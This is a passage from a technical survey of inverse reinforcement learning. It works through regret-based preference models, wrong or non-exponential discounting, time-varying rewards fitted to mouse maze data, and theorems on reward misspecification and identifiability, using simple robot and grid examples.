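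A robot that plans with these numbers still takes route B, as it should. Knox and colleagues prove that this holds generally, because an agent's total reward is at most zero and reaches zero only if the agent acts optimally. They suggest this is why the summed-reward model works so well in practice despite describing people poorly. The result could also explain why developers can train chatbots to maximise the score of each reply without adding up rewards over the conversation. If the score is an advantage, choosing the highest-scoring reply is the right policy.

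The guarantee holds only in the environment where people gave their preferences. Once boards cover the puddles, route A is the best, but its first step still carries the old penalty of 2. RUDDER's credits have the same problem, and rewards inferred from demonstrations can have it too. In the causal-entropy model, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), so Lazzati and Metelli's centroid is also an advantage, which is why it kept rewarding the walk to an unplugged charger.

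Estimation errors cause problems even in the original environment. If the fitted values make a loop even slightly positive, the agent can repeat it forever. If every loop is negative, the agent has an incentive to finish, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared planning with the fitted advantage against taking the action with the highest advantage, in 1,080 runs on small grids. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which approach did better in 73 of them. Adding segments that continue past the end of an episode, with no further reward, moved the best action's value in each state closer to zero but didn't remove the bias. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend acting on the advantage directly if one believes that people judge by regret.

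### When the judge is wrong about the future

Using regret also requires assuming that people know which actions are best. Marklund and Van Roy object that people often don't, and that this is one reason for building AI systems. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. This person will prefer a segment in which the robot heads left. An observer who knows how the grid really works, and assumes that the person does too, will conclude that something on the left is valuable.

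They propose that people judge a segment by its rewards plus what they expect to follow:

score = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(final state)

V is the person's own estimate and may be wrong. The observer fits r and V together, so V can account for the mistaken belief about the grid while r still represents the person's actual goal. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r then ranks whole futures correctly if a reward can express the person's goals and the person compares segments by imagining how each would continue, using one fixed picture of how the world works.

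Separating the step rewards r from V requires pairs of segments that start in different states. If both segments in every pair started in the same state, shaping could move value from V into r without changing any preference.

The table shows their analysis of which models recover a person's goals from unlimited preferences.

| How the person judges | Observer fits summed reward | Observer fits regret | Observer fits reward plus continuation |
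|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Reward plus continuation | No | No | Yes |

In the row for regret with correct beliefs, "yes" means only that the fitted reward ranks policies correctly in the original environment. The continuation model is the safest of the three, but it can't help if people judge by regret and have wrong beliefs.

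The method also needs a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two judges who both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed that the edges wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it took about 15,000 comparisons, over eight times as many as the delivery study collected, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because the expected continuations then cancel out.

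The delivery study helps little in choosing between the regret and continuation models. Its participants had learned the rules, and when a judge has correct beliefs and luck plays no part, the two models differ only in whether the judge allows for how good the starting position was. A better test would deliberately give people false beliefs, for example that a map's edges wrap around, but Marklund and Van Roy used only simulated judges.

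## Discounting and weights that change over time

Most of the methods so far assume that the discount factor is known and that the weights stay fixed for the whole trajectory. If either assumption is wrong, the fitted weights can be wrong even when they reproduce the behaviour exactly.

### What a wrong discount factor does to the weights

Suppose a robot can stay where it is, for a reward of 0, or set out for a charger n steps away. Each step costs w₁, and charging is worth w₂ when the robot arrives. It can't turn back, so under the maximum-entropy model its log-odds of setting out are

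−w₁(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + γⁿw₂

With w₁ = 1, w₂ = 5 and γ = 0.9, the robot sets out 97 per cent of the time when the charger is one step away and 72 per cent when it is three steps away. An observer can solve for both weights from these two percentages, but the result depends on the discount factor the observer assumes.

| Assumed γ | w₁ | w₂ | Predicted chance of setting out for a charger 5 steps away |
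|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 6.92 | 57% |
| 0.9 (true) | 1 | 5 | 24% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 4.78 | 16% |

All three rows fit the observed choices exactly. With γ = 0.5, discounting alone explains the robot's weaker preference for the distant charger, so the observer concludes that the robot gives walking zero weight. Choices at a third distance would reveal the error, since three observations are enough to fit γ along with the two weights.

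That remedy works because there are only two components. If every state can have its own reward, some other reward always makes up for the wrong discount factor. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, derive it for rewards that the agent receives on entering a state:

r′(s) = r(s) + (γ_true − γ_assumed) V(s)

Here V(s) is the state's value in the causal-entropy model. Entering s gives the agent r(s) now and γ_true V(s) later. An observer who assumes too small a discount factor underestimates the later part and adds the difference to r(s). If the square next to the charger has a value of 5, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 when the true one is 0.9 gives that square an extra reward of 2. That extra reward would remain if someone unplugged the charger, even though the robot only passes through the square to reach the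 charger.

### Several agents with unknown discount factors

The observer could infer the charger's worth from the two corridor robots because it knew their discount factors. If it didn't know them, it could infer only that (γ₁ − γ₂)q = 1.2 from the difference between the robots' log-odds of walking. The charger would be worth 3 if the factors differed by 0.4, or 12 if they differed by 0.1.

Yao and colleagues study experts who share a reward and an environment but plan over different, unknown horizons. One of their examples is intensive care, where some teams take patients off ventilators sooner than others, which they interpret as a smaller discount factor. For each expert k, state s and action a, the causal-entropy model requires

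log πₖ(a | s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′) + γₖVₖ(s′)] − Vₖ(s)

With n states and m actions, each expert adds mn equations but only n unknowns, the values Vₖ. The experts share one reward, which adds another n unknowns. With enough experts, wrong discount factors therefore tend to make the equations inconsistent.

In three small simulated problems with three experts each, Yao and colleagues tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. Only the true combination had a solution. When they used two experts in one of these problems, every pair of different discount factors had exactly one reward as a solution, up to a constant. About 40 per cent of those rewards transferred badly, and agents that planned with them in new environments lost more than half of the achievable value on average.

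Trying every combination is slow, so Yao and colleagues use an outer search that proposes discount factors and an inner step that fits the reward. Searching for the reward and discount factors that together maximise a discounted likelihood of the experts' actions does not work, because γ also determines how much later actions count in that likelihood. Changing γ can therefore raise the likelihood without improving the fit.

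The algorithm for noisy experts ranked the discount factors correctly in all three problems, but most of its estimates were too high. In one problem, it estimated true values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 as 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. It matches the experts' component totals only to within a tolerance, so it accepts solutions that the exact equations would rule out. An observer could use it to tell which expert is more patient, but not by how much. If the experts never make mistakes, even unlimited data usually give only a range for each discount factor, because the same policy is often optimal at nearby values, such as 0.5 and 0.51.

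### Agents whose preferences reverse

Researchers who study human and animal behaviour often find that *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), fits the data better than exponential discounting, which multiplies it by γᵗ. Under hyperbolic discounting, an agent's preference between two future rewards can reverse as they get closer. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never allows such reversals.

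*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the agent initially values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 and prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. After buying the membership, however, the agent values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home.

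The agent's behaviour depends on how it deals with this reversal. The last column below gives the exponential discount factors that would explain each agent's behaviour if the observer already knew the rewards.

| Agent | Behaviour | Exponential γ that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps to its first plan | Buys and exercises | 0.59 or more |
| Naive: replans at every step without foreseeing the reversal | Buys, then goes home | None |
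| Sophisticated: foresees the reversal | Goes home at once | 0.59 or less |

An observer who assumes exponential discounting, and fits the rewards to the naive agent's behaviour, has to conclude that it likes buying memberships.

Skalse and Abate define noisy versions of all three agents and ask what one could learn about the reward from unlimited observation. For naive and sophisticated agents, behaviour determines the reward up to a kind of potential shaping. Unlike ordinary shaping, this kind has no simple formula, so one has to calculate it backwards from the end of the episode.

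An observer may want to know what a person whose preferences reverse would do if they discounted consistently. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment whose episodes must end, the observer can't work this out from behaviour alone unless both kinds of discounting treat the first step of delay equally. For every reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under the new discounting. The same is true when both kinds of discounting are exponential but have different discount factors. In the corridor, the behaviour at γ = 0.9 fitted both a valuable charger and a worthless one, but a robot with γ = 0.5 should stay if the charger is valuable and walk if it is worthless.

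The proof allows any reward function and assumes that the observer sees only one environment. Limiting the reward to a short list of components or observing a second environment could still provide the missing information.

### Weights that drift

Someone who watched the naive agent buy a membership and leave might think that it had stopped caring about fitness. Allowing the reward to change during a trajectory makes many more explanations possible. Cao and colleagues' formula then applies separately at each moment:

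rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + Vₜ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* explains that the observer can choose any values Vₜ at every step, as long as they are zero after the last one. For a maze with 127 places and trips of 20 steps, that leaves 2,540 free numbers, so the observer needs a prior about how rewards change over time.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that the weights drift slowly. Their method, DIRL, learns a few "goal maps" uₖ, each of which gives a reward for every place, and the weight αₖ,ₜ of each map at every moment:

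rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

αₖ,ₜ = αₖ,ₜ₋₁ + εₖ,ₜ

The changes ε are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ², so the weights follow a random walk. In the fit, this adds a penalty of (αₖ,ₜ − αₖ,ₜ₋₁)² / (2σ²) for each change, which makes sudden jumps unlikely unless the data strongly support them. Two maps for the maze require only 2 × (127 + 20) = 294 numbers. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps and the weights. It selects the number of maps, σ and the discount factor that best predict trajectories left out of the fit.

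DIRL assumes that the animal plans at each moment as if its current weights will never change. If a mouse heads home because it expects to be tired soon, DIRL will infer that it already wants to be home.

Ashwood and colleagues applied DIRL to recordings of mice in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten thirsty mice had access to a water port, while ten others had as much water as they wanted outside the maze and no port inside it. Each group explored for seven hours. The researchers selected about 200 similar trips per group, leaving out each mouse's first 25 or so, and set aside a fifth of the rest for testing.

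Two maps were enough for the thirsty mice, one with a high reward at the water port and a "home" map with a high reward at the entrance. The reward for water started high and then fell, and after about six seconds the entrance had the higher reward. For the other mice, DIRL found a similar home map and an "explore" map that rewarded many places in the maze but penalised staying at the entrance. In both groups, DIRL predicted the test trips much better than two methods with fixed rewards.

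The weight curves are harder to interpret than the rewards, because different maps can produce the same rewards with different weights. For example, α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ equals α₁(u₁ + u₂) + (α₂ − α₁)u₂, so replacing the first map with the sum of both changes the second curve from α₂ to α₂ − α₁. The priors favour some combinations over others, but that isn't evidence that the animal divides its goals in the same way.

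### Goals that switch

An animal might instead pursue one goal for a while and then change to another. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, model this with a hidden *mode* z. In their method, SWIRL, each mode has its own reward, which can depend on the previous place as well as the current one:

reward at time t = r_z(sₜ, sₜ₋₁), where z = zₜ

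probability of the next mode = P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ)

The second line allows an animal to change goals at a particular place, for example after reaching the water. The algorithm estimates the probability of each mode at every step, refits the rewards and switching probabilities using those estimates, and repeats.

SWIRL doesn't need the trips to be similar. Ke and colleagues divided the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps and found three modes, which they called water, home and explore. Letting switches between modes depend on the mouse's location improved predictions for held-out stretches, as did letting rewards depend on its previous location. In explore mode, the inferred reward for a mouse at the water port was higher for leaving (1.0) than for staying (0.4). This makes sense because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

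The second dataset recorded mice in an empty arena as sequences of nine common behaviours, such as sniffing and grooming. Here, by contrast, adding memory to the rewards made held-out predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this happened because they had merged repeated behaviours, so one step could last much longer than another. The result also shows that held-out tests can penalise unnecessary parameters.

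This dataset included measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. SWIRL used only behaviour to fit the rewards, yet in two of the five modes the fitted rewards correlated with average changes in dopamine, at 0.40 and 0.48. These correlations are modest, but they are the most direct evidence in these studies that the fitted rewards reflect something in the animal.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the switching probabilities with a small neural network that has memory. Their method, PRISM, can therefore represent switches that depend on a long history, such as growing frustration. At each step the network gives each intention k a share fₖ, and the method then adjusts these shares according to how well each intention explains the action:

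probability of intention k = fₖ πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) / Σⱼ fⱼ πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

It uses these probabilities to weight the steps when fitting each intention's reward. For the mouse maze, Sheng and colleagues also penalised sudden changes in the shares.

In a simulated test, an agent became more likely to give up on its goal each time it hit a barrier. Sheng and colleagues state that PRISM recovered state values most accurately for both of the agent's intentions, pursuing the goal and giving up, but their table shows this only for giving up. For pursuing the goal, a method with a single fixed reward had an average error of 2.06, compared with 2.40 for PRISM.

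On the mouse data, PRISM with three intentions had a log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 52 and 48 per cent for the mouse's actual action. The comparison may not be fair, because the network's input at each step includes the action that the model is supposed to predict. Suppose a mouse with no goal turns left or right at random, and the model has one intention that always predicts a left turn and another that always predicts a right turn. A network whose input includes the turn can select the matching intention each time, so the model "predicts" every turn correctly.

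More intentions make this easier, and the scores did keep rising:

| Intentions | Mouse maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The robot data came from people operating an arm by remote control. With four intentions, PRISM divided these recordings into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. With five or more, the segments became too short to interpret, even though the score kept improving. Sheng and colleagues therefore chose the number of intentions partly by whether they could name each one, so the likelihood doesn't show how many goals the demonstrators had.

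### As few switches or components as possible

*Efficient Reward Identification* makes no assumption about what causes the reward to change. Its first method looks for the sequence of rewards with the fewest switches:

minimise the number of times t at which rₜ₊₁ ≠ rₜ

Every reward must also satisfy the equation for rₜ given earlier. The policy can change even when the reward doesn't. For example, as a deadline approaches, a robot may give up on a charger it can no longer reach in time.

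The algorithm works backwards through the episode:

1. Start at the end, where the value of the future is zero.
2. Find the earliest time from which one constant reward explains the policy up to the end. To do this, test a time halfway back. If a constant reward fits, try an earlier time, and otherwise try a later one.
3. Record a switch at the time found. Use the state values at that time as the future values for the steps before it.
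4. Repeat until reaching the start of the episode.

Each test solves a set of linear equations, and a 50-step episode needs about six tests per switch. Making each stretch as long as possible gives the fewest switches, because a reward that explains a stretch also explains any part of it.

Several constant rewards may explain the later stretch, and each can give different future values for the stretch before it. This doesn't affect the number of switches. If the future values change by δ(s), adding δ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) δ(s′) to the earlier reward at every step cancels the effect and keeps that reward constant. (The published proof changes only the last step's reward, which would itself create a switch, but this correction fixes it.)

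With an exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches in simulated 50-step episodes on a 25-square grid. With a policy estimated from demonstrations, it needed 8 million trajectories to find all five every time. It found an average of 3.5 with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. The method allows for estimation error, so when data are scarce it tends to miss switches rather than report false ones. The mouse studies had a few hundred trajectories, far too few for this approach without stronger assumptions.

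The paper's second method looks for rewards that combine as few components as possible. It puts the reward for each moment in a column of a matrix:

minimise rank [r₀ r₁ … r_T₋₁]

The rank of the matrix is the number of independent components needed to build all its columns. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the algorithm minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. The resulting rewards have the same form as DIRL's, rₜ = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ, but the weights can change abruptly from one step to the next.

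The researchers tested whether the rewards transferred by learning them from a simulated agent's exact policy in an open grid, then planning with them in two changed grids. The table shows the log-likelihood of the simulated agent's behaviour in the changed grids (higher is better).

| Reward | Barrier added | Squares that are hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.25 | −1.22 |
| Fewest components | −1.25 | −1.24 |
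| DIRL | −1.35 | −1.28 |
| Fixed reward, given the true components | −1.32 | −1.33 |

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* came close to the true reward in both grids. DIRL did worse than a fixed reward when there was a barrier, even though the agent's weights changed over time. The fixed method had the advantage of being given the reward components, but the result shows that a more flexible reward doesn't always transfer better.

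### A changing cost for human reaching

In their study of human reaching, Mehrdad and colleagues extended MO-IRL to give every short time window its own weights:

total cost = Σ over windows j of wⱼ · Φⱼ

Φⱼ lists the totals of seven cost terms within window j: hand velocity, energy, a measure of joint movement that accounts for the arm's mass, joint acceleration, change in torque, joint velocity, and torque. Each window contains only two recorded moments, so the method has seven weights for every four joint angles and four joint velocities. It has no prior that keeps the weights in neighbouring windows similar.

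The researchers had 20 reaches from each of the five postures for each of the 15 people, and fitted weights at three levels of generality. The table compares the average errors in the predicted joint angles with those from the earlier study that used fixed weights.

| Fitted separately for | Sets of weights | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Each person and posture | 75 | 9.59° |
| Each person | 15 | 12.5° |
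| Everyone together | 1 | 12.5° |
| Earlier study with fixed weights | – | 15.44° |

The abstract reports a 27 per cent reduction in error, based on an overall error of 11.17 degrees for the two more general fits. The 11.17 appears to be a copying error, because the overall figures for the shoulder, the elbow and their average are identical to those for the fifth posture in the most specific fit. The errors for the five postures in the general fits average about 12.5 degrees, which is a reduction of about a fifth.

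The single set of weights for everyone is the best evidence that the improvement is more than overfitting. The researchers fitted it to only 75 of the 1,500 reaches, yet its average error was lower than the earlier study's in all five postures. The gain was large for the first posture (7.8 degrees compared with 16.2) but small for the fifth (14.8 compared with 15.5). Fitting each posture separately reduced the error by about three more degrees, either because the cost function depends on posture or because those fits pick up details that don't generalise.

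Joint acceleration dominated the fitted cost, with its weight highest near the start and end of each reach. Mehrdad and colleagues see this as support for a single principle behind reaching movements. The comparison with the earlier study doesn't isolate the effect of changing weights, because that study also used a different fitting method and didn't match joint velocities. Mehrdad and colleagues don't report a comparison with MO-IRL using the same seven terms and fixed weights, which would isolate that effect. A changing weight on acceleration could also make up for a missing cost term, such as a constant penalty on abrupt starts and stops.

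### Did the goals change?

Better predictions on held-out trajectories show that the pattern a model fits is real, but the pattern need not come from changing goals. Suppose a robot charges its battery and then goes home. If the model's state contains only the robot's location, the observer needs one reward before charging and another afterwards. If the state also records whether the robot has charged, one fixed reward explains the whole trip, and the two models can make identical predictions.

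If the charger is broken, a model whose weights depend only on time, like DIRL, predicts that the robot will go home on schedule with an empty battery, while the fixed reward with memory predicts that it will keep looking for power. In the mouse maze, an experimenter could turn off the water port on some trips and see whether the mice still left after the usual few seconds. The existing recordings may contain similar cases, because a mouse that returned to the port within 90 seconds got no water.

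SWIRL's results make memory a serious alternative to changing weights. Its rewards fitted the maze data better when they depended on the previous place, and Ke and colleagues found that remembering two or three previous places improved predictions further. But their main comparison didn't include a model with memory and only one reward, so the water and home modes could be parts of a single unchanging goal, to drink and then leave.

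The scale of the weights measures how consistently the mouse chooses, so a change in the weights can also reflect a change in consistency. If all the weights shrink towards the end of a trip, the mouse may want the same things but choose less carefully because it is tired. Only a change in the weights relative to each other suggests that its priorities have shifted.

Simulation could show how often the extra parameters create apparent changes by chance. The observer would generate as many trips as in the real data from the best model with fixed weights, then fit the model with changing weights to them. If the fitted weights vary as much as they do for the real mice, and the predictions improve by as much, the mouse data provide no evidence that the goals changed.

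## When the demonstrator or the components are modelled wrongly

The weights fitted to the ten runs in the puddle room, 0.693 for each step and 1.320 for each puddle, depend on the assumptions that the robot cares only about steps and puddles, chooses as the maximum-entropy model describes, and knows about all three routes. If any of these is false, the model is *misspecified*, meaning it doesn't match how the robot really produced its behaviour.

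| What really happened | True w₁ | True w₂ | Chance of taking 6 dry steps over 4 steps with 1 puddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything was as assumed | 0.693 | 1.320 | 48% |
| A machine made noise beside two steps of route B, and each noisy step cost the robot 1 | 0.693 | 2.320 | 72% |
| The robot picked a route at random on 15% of runs | 1.099 | 1.832 | 42% |
| The robot failed to notice route B on 20% of runs | 0.693 | 1.869 | 62% |

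All four robots take B, A and C in the proportions 7 to 2 to 1, so an observer who fits the usual model gets the same estimates, 0.693 and 1.320, for each one. More runs would only make the observer more confident in these estimates. The last column shows how much the predictions should have differed in a quiet room where the robot sees both options.

### A component missing from the list

The noise lowers the return of route B by 2. An observer who doesn't know about the machine sees the robot take B less often than a robot that avoids puddles should, and infers too small a penalty for puddles. The estimate of w₂ is therefore 1 too low. The estimate of w₁ is still right because it comes from comparing A with C, and neither route is noisy.

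If the machine stood beside one step of C instead, both estimates would be 1 too high. The observer would infer that the robot chooses C less often because of its extra step, which raises the estimate of w₁. The estimated puddle weight would then have to rise too, to explain why the robot still accepts the two extra steps on B.

The matrix D from earlier, which compares each route's component totals with those of A, gives the general rule. If the missing component has weight w₃, and d lists its totals relative to A, the errors u in the fitted weights satisfy

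D u = w₃ d

Three routes give two equations for the two weights, so the fit is still perfect. More equations than weights usually have no exact solution, and the poor fit can serve as a warning. Suppose the room with noise beside B also had a quiet route with five steps and one puddle. The fitted weights predict that the robot takes it 1.9 times as often as A, but the true figure is 5.1. We can't identify the cause from the mismatch, because a robot that sometimes overlooks B would also depart from the prediction, taking the new route 3.2 times as often as A.

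The observer can also include the right component but measure it badly. Suppose the robot dislikes deep water and the puddles on C are a quarter deeper than those on A, but the observer counts wet steps and ignores their depth. The 7–2–1 split then comes from a time weight of 0.253, and the observer's estimate of 0.693 is nearly three times the true value.

### Accidents, unseen options and long plans

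A recorded trajectory doesn't show whether the demonstrator chose the path or ended up on it by accident. In the ten runs, a single trip along C determined w₁. If the robot had set out along A on that trip and skidded onto C, the longer path, we could not infer from the trip how heavily the robot weighs an extra step.

Demonstrators also choose without knowing all their options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. An observer who assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A robot that never sees route B has to wade, and an observer who thinks the robot rejected B will infer that w₂ is less than w₁, however heavily the robot's true reward penalises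 water.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four small grids, with unknown weights for lava and time. For every type of error they tried, the median loss was zero. They also proved that the errors cancel out on average if the demonstrator would do the same thing with either set of options and each set is equally likely to be the real one. The worst losses came when the demonstrator lacked the best option and each set contained options that the other didn't. On a fifth grid, the demonstrator considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so had to cross lava. The learner assumed that the demonstrator had rejected a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This mistake reduced the learner's return by 0.666, on a scale where the goal was worth 2.

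Long plans create another problem, because a completely wrong reward can predict them well. Suppose a gardener digs for 99 days and harvests on the hundredth. A model in which the gardener enjoys digging gets 99 days right. A model with the correct goal that wrongly predicts a few days of rest may get only 97 right, so an observer who compares predictions will choose the wrong reward. The error would show if a neighbour offered free vegetables, because the first model predicts that the gardener will keep digging.

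### Separating goals from ability

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to infer the demonstrator's shortcomings along with the reward. They describe an agent by its reward R and its *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A planner and reward explain an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their analysis assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works.

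One possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy π. This planner is compatible with any reward, so observing π rules out no rewards. The table shows four explanations for why a robot takes route B.

| Planner | Reward | Route taken | Route taken with the puddles boarded over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best route | −1 per step, −2 more per puddle | B | A |
| Chooses the worst route | +1 per step, +2 more per puddle | B | A |
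| Takes B out of habit | Always 0 | B | B |
| Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action that follows B, 0 for others | B | B |

Boarding over the puddles would show whether the robot takes B out of habit. No such experiment can separate the top two rows, because the worst route under the opposite reward is always the best route under the original one. Adding environments can resolve some other ambiguities, but not this one. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the robot, since they would drain the floor if one explanation were right and flood it if the other were. Mindermann and Armstrong note that whatever policy a helper follows, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

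Scientists often choose among explanations by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward produces π, so a program for both is also nearly a program for π. It can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
2. The explanations in the bottom two rows need only π and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.
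3. Reversing the sign of the reward and the planner's response to it also takes very little code. The true reward and its opposite are therefore about equally simple.
4. An explanation that people would consider reasonable has to specify every bias in detail, so it is longer than the ones in the bottom two rows.

The proof covers the first three steps, provided that the programming language can express these operations briefly. This condition is needed because one could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the true explanation. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support with an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of human planning would have to include such differences. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between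 cultures, between individuals, and with the order of questions. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't distinguish the true reward from its opposite.

### Assumptions that could settle it

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope a few simple ones would be enough for a learning algorithm.

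Researchers usually assume that the demonstrator is roughly rational, which rules out a planner that seeks the worst route. Mindermann and Armstrong consider this assumption too strong because people's mistakes are systematic. They think that starting with a noisily rational planner and adjusting it to fit the behaviour is promising. However, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Rohin Shah and others found it difficult to learn biases from demonstrations of similar tasks without prior knowledge.

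Knowing what kind of mistake the demonstrator makes can help a great deal. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated several kinds of irrational demonstrator on random decision problems and in a driving environment. The observer's inferences were far worse when it wrongly assumed noisy rationality than when it modelled the irrationality correctly. In one example, a demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes the demonstrator saw both will conclude that the distant reward isn't much better.

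Other kinds of data can also settle the question. If a person says they hate getting wet, it is unlikely that they love puddles and plan badly. But speech is behaviour too, so the observer has to assume that the person means what they say.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Any model of how a demonstrator makes choices will contain some errors. Skalse (2025) remarks in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology.

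Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. They assume an observer who has unlimited data and finds a reward that reproduces the behaviour exactly under the assumed model. The reward can assign any value to each combination of state, action and next state. The table shows when the inferred reward is sure to agree with the true one.

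| The observer assumes | Ranks all policies correctly | Has the right optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Never guaranteed | Only if the model is exactly right and the demonstrator uses every optimal action |
| Noisy rationality | If the only error is in how consistent the demonstrator is | If the demonstrator tries every action and takes the optimal ones most often |
| Causal entropy | If the only error is in how consistent the demonstrator is | No simple condition known |

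Noisy rationality here means Ramachandran and Amir's model, which values each action as if the best actions will follow it. The robot that picks at random on 15 per cent of runs meets the condition in the last column. The observer gets the robot's weights wrong but still correctly identifies B as the robot's best route. With a short list of components, the guarantee of identifying the best route also requires that some set of weights reproduce the behaviour exactly, as one does here.

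Confusing noisy rationality with causal entropy can reverse the inferred ranking of rewards. Suppose a hall has three exits worth 0 each, while a side room has one exit worth 1. Under the causal-entropy model, having more options adds to a state's value, so the hall is worth log 3 = 1.10 and the side room 1. A robot following this model enters the hall 52 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will wrongly conclude that the hall contains the better exit.

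### How a small error can produce a large one

Both models also need the correct discount factor and transition probabilities to guarantee the right optimal policies. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct value would give a nearly correct reward. They tested this mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where they measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences in scale and shaping. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

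Their example for transition probabilities is a slippery floor. Suppose a robot that steers right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for either diagonal. If each function gives the corresponding leftward moves the negatives of these values, both have the same average reward for every action, so the robot behaves identically under either. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, it would steer right under the first function and left under the second.

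If the observer wrongly thinks the demonstrator's floor is dry, the observer will infer the same reward in both cases. Since the two true rewards are opposites on a dry floor, the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. Skalse and Abate prove that an error this large is possible whenever the assumed transition probabilities are even slightly wrong. The same is true of the discount factor, unless actions don't affect where the agent goes.

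Small errors in the observed policy can do even more damage, because they can reverse the inferred goals. A robot with weights of 0.001 and 0.002 has the opposite goals to one with weights of −0.001 and −0.002, but both take each of the three routes a third of the time, to within a tenth of a percentage point. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem when rewards are unrestricted, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour. The proof covers any model in which small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, provided the model allows every reward of some fixed size.

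These theorems show what can go wrong but not how often. Skalse and Abate point out that limiting the possible rewards might exclude the problematic pairs. For example, a reward that doesn't depend on the next state can't differ between straight and diagonal moves. But a limit helps only if the true reward satisfies it, which it wouldn't if the list of components left out the noisy machine.

### When small errors stay small

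Hong and colleagues are more optimistic about fitting a fixed set of weights. They do show that, with continuous actions, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the observer's model and still lead to a large error in the weights. However, their construction changes the probabilities of exactly the actions in the dataset, which they think is unlikely to happen in practice. Under stronger conditions, they prove that

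average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × KL(demonstrator ‖ model)

The KL term compares the two sets of action probabilities at the true weights, averaged over the states visited. The number c is the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood and must be positive for both the demonstrator and the model.

In the puddle room, the curvature in the shallowest direction was about 0.04, so 2/c is at least 50. For the machine beside route B, the KL term is 0.30, so the bound allows a squared error of 15 or more, but the actual squared error is 1. With route C closed, c is zero and the bound no longer applies. The same is true of unrestricted rewards, because shaping never changes the likelihood. Hong and colleagues' result and Skalse and Abate's can therefore both be true.

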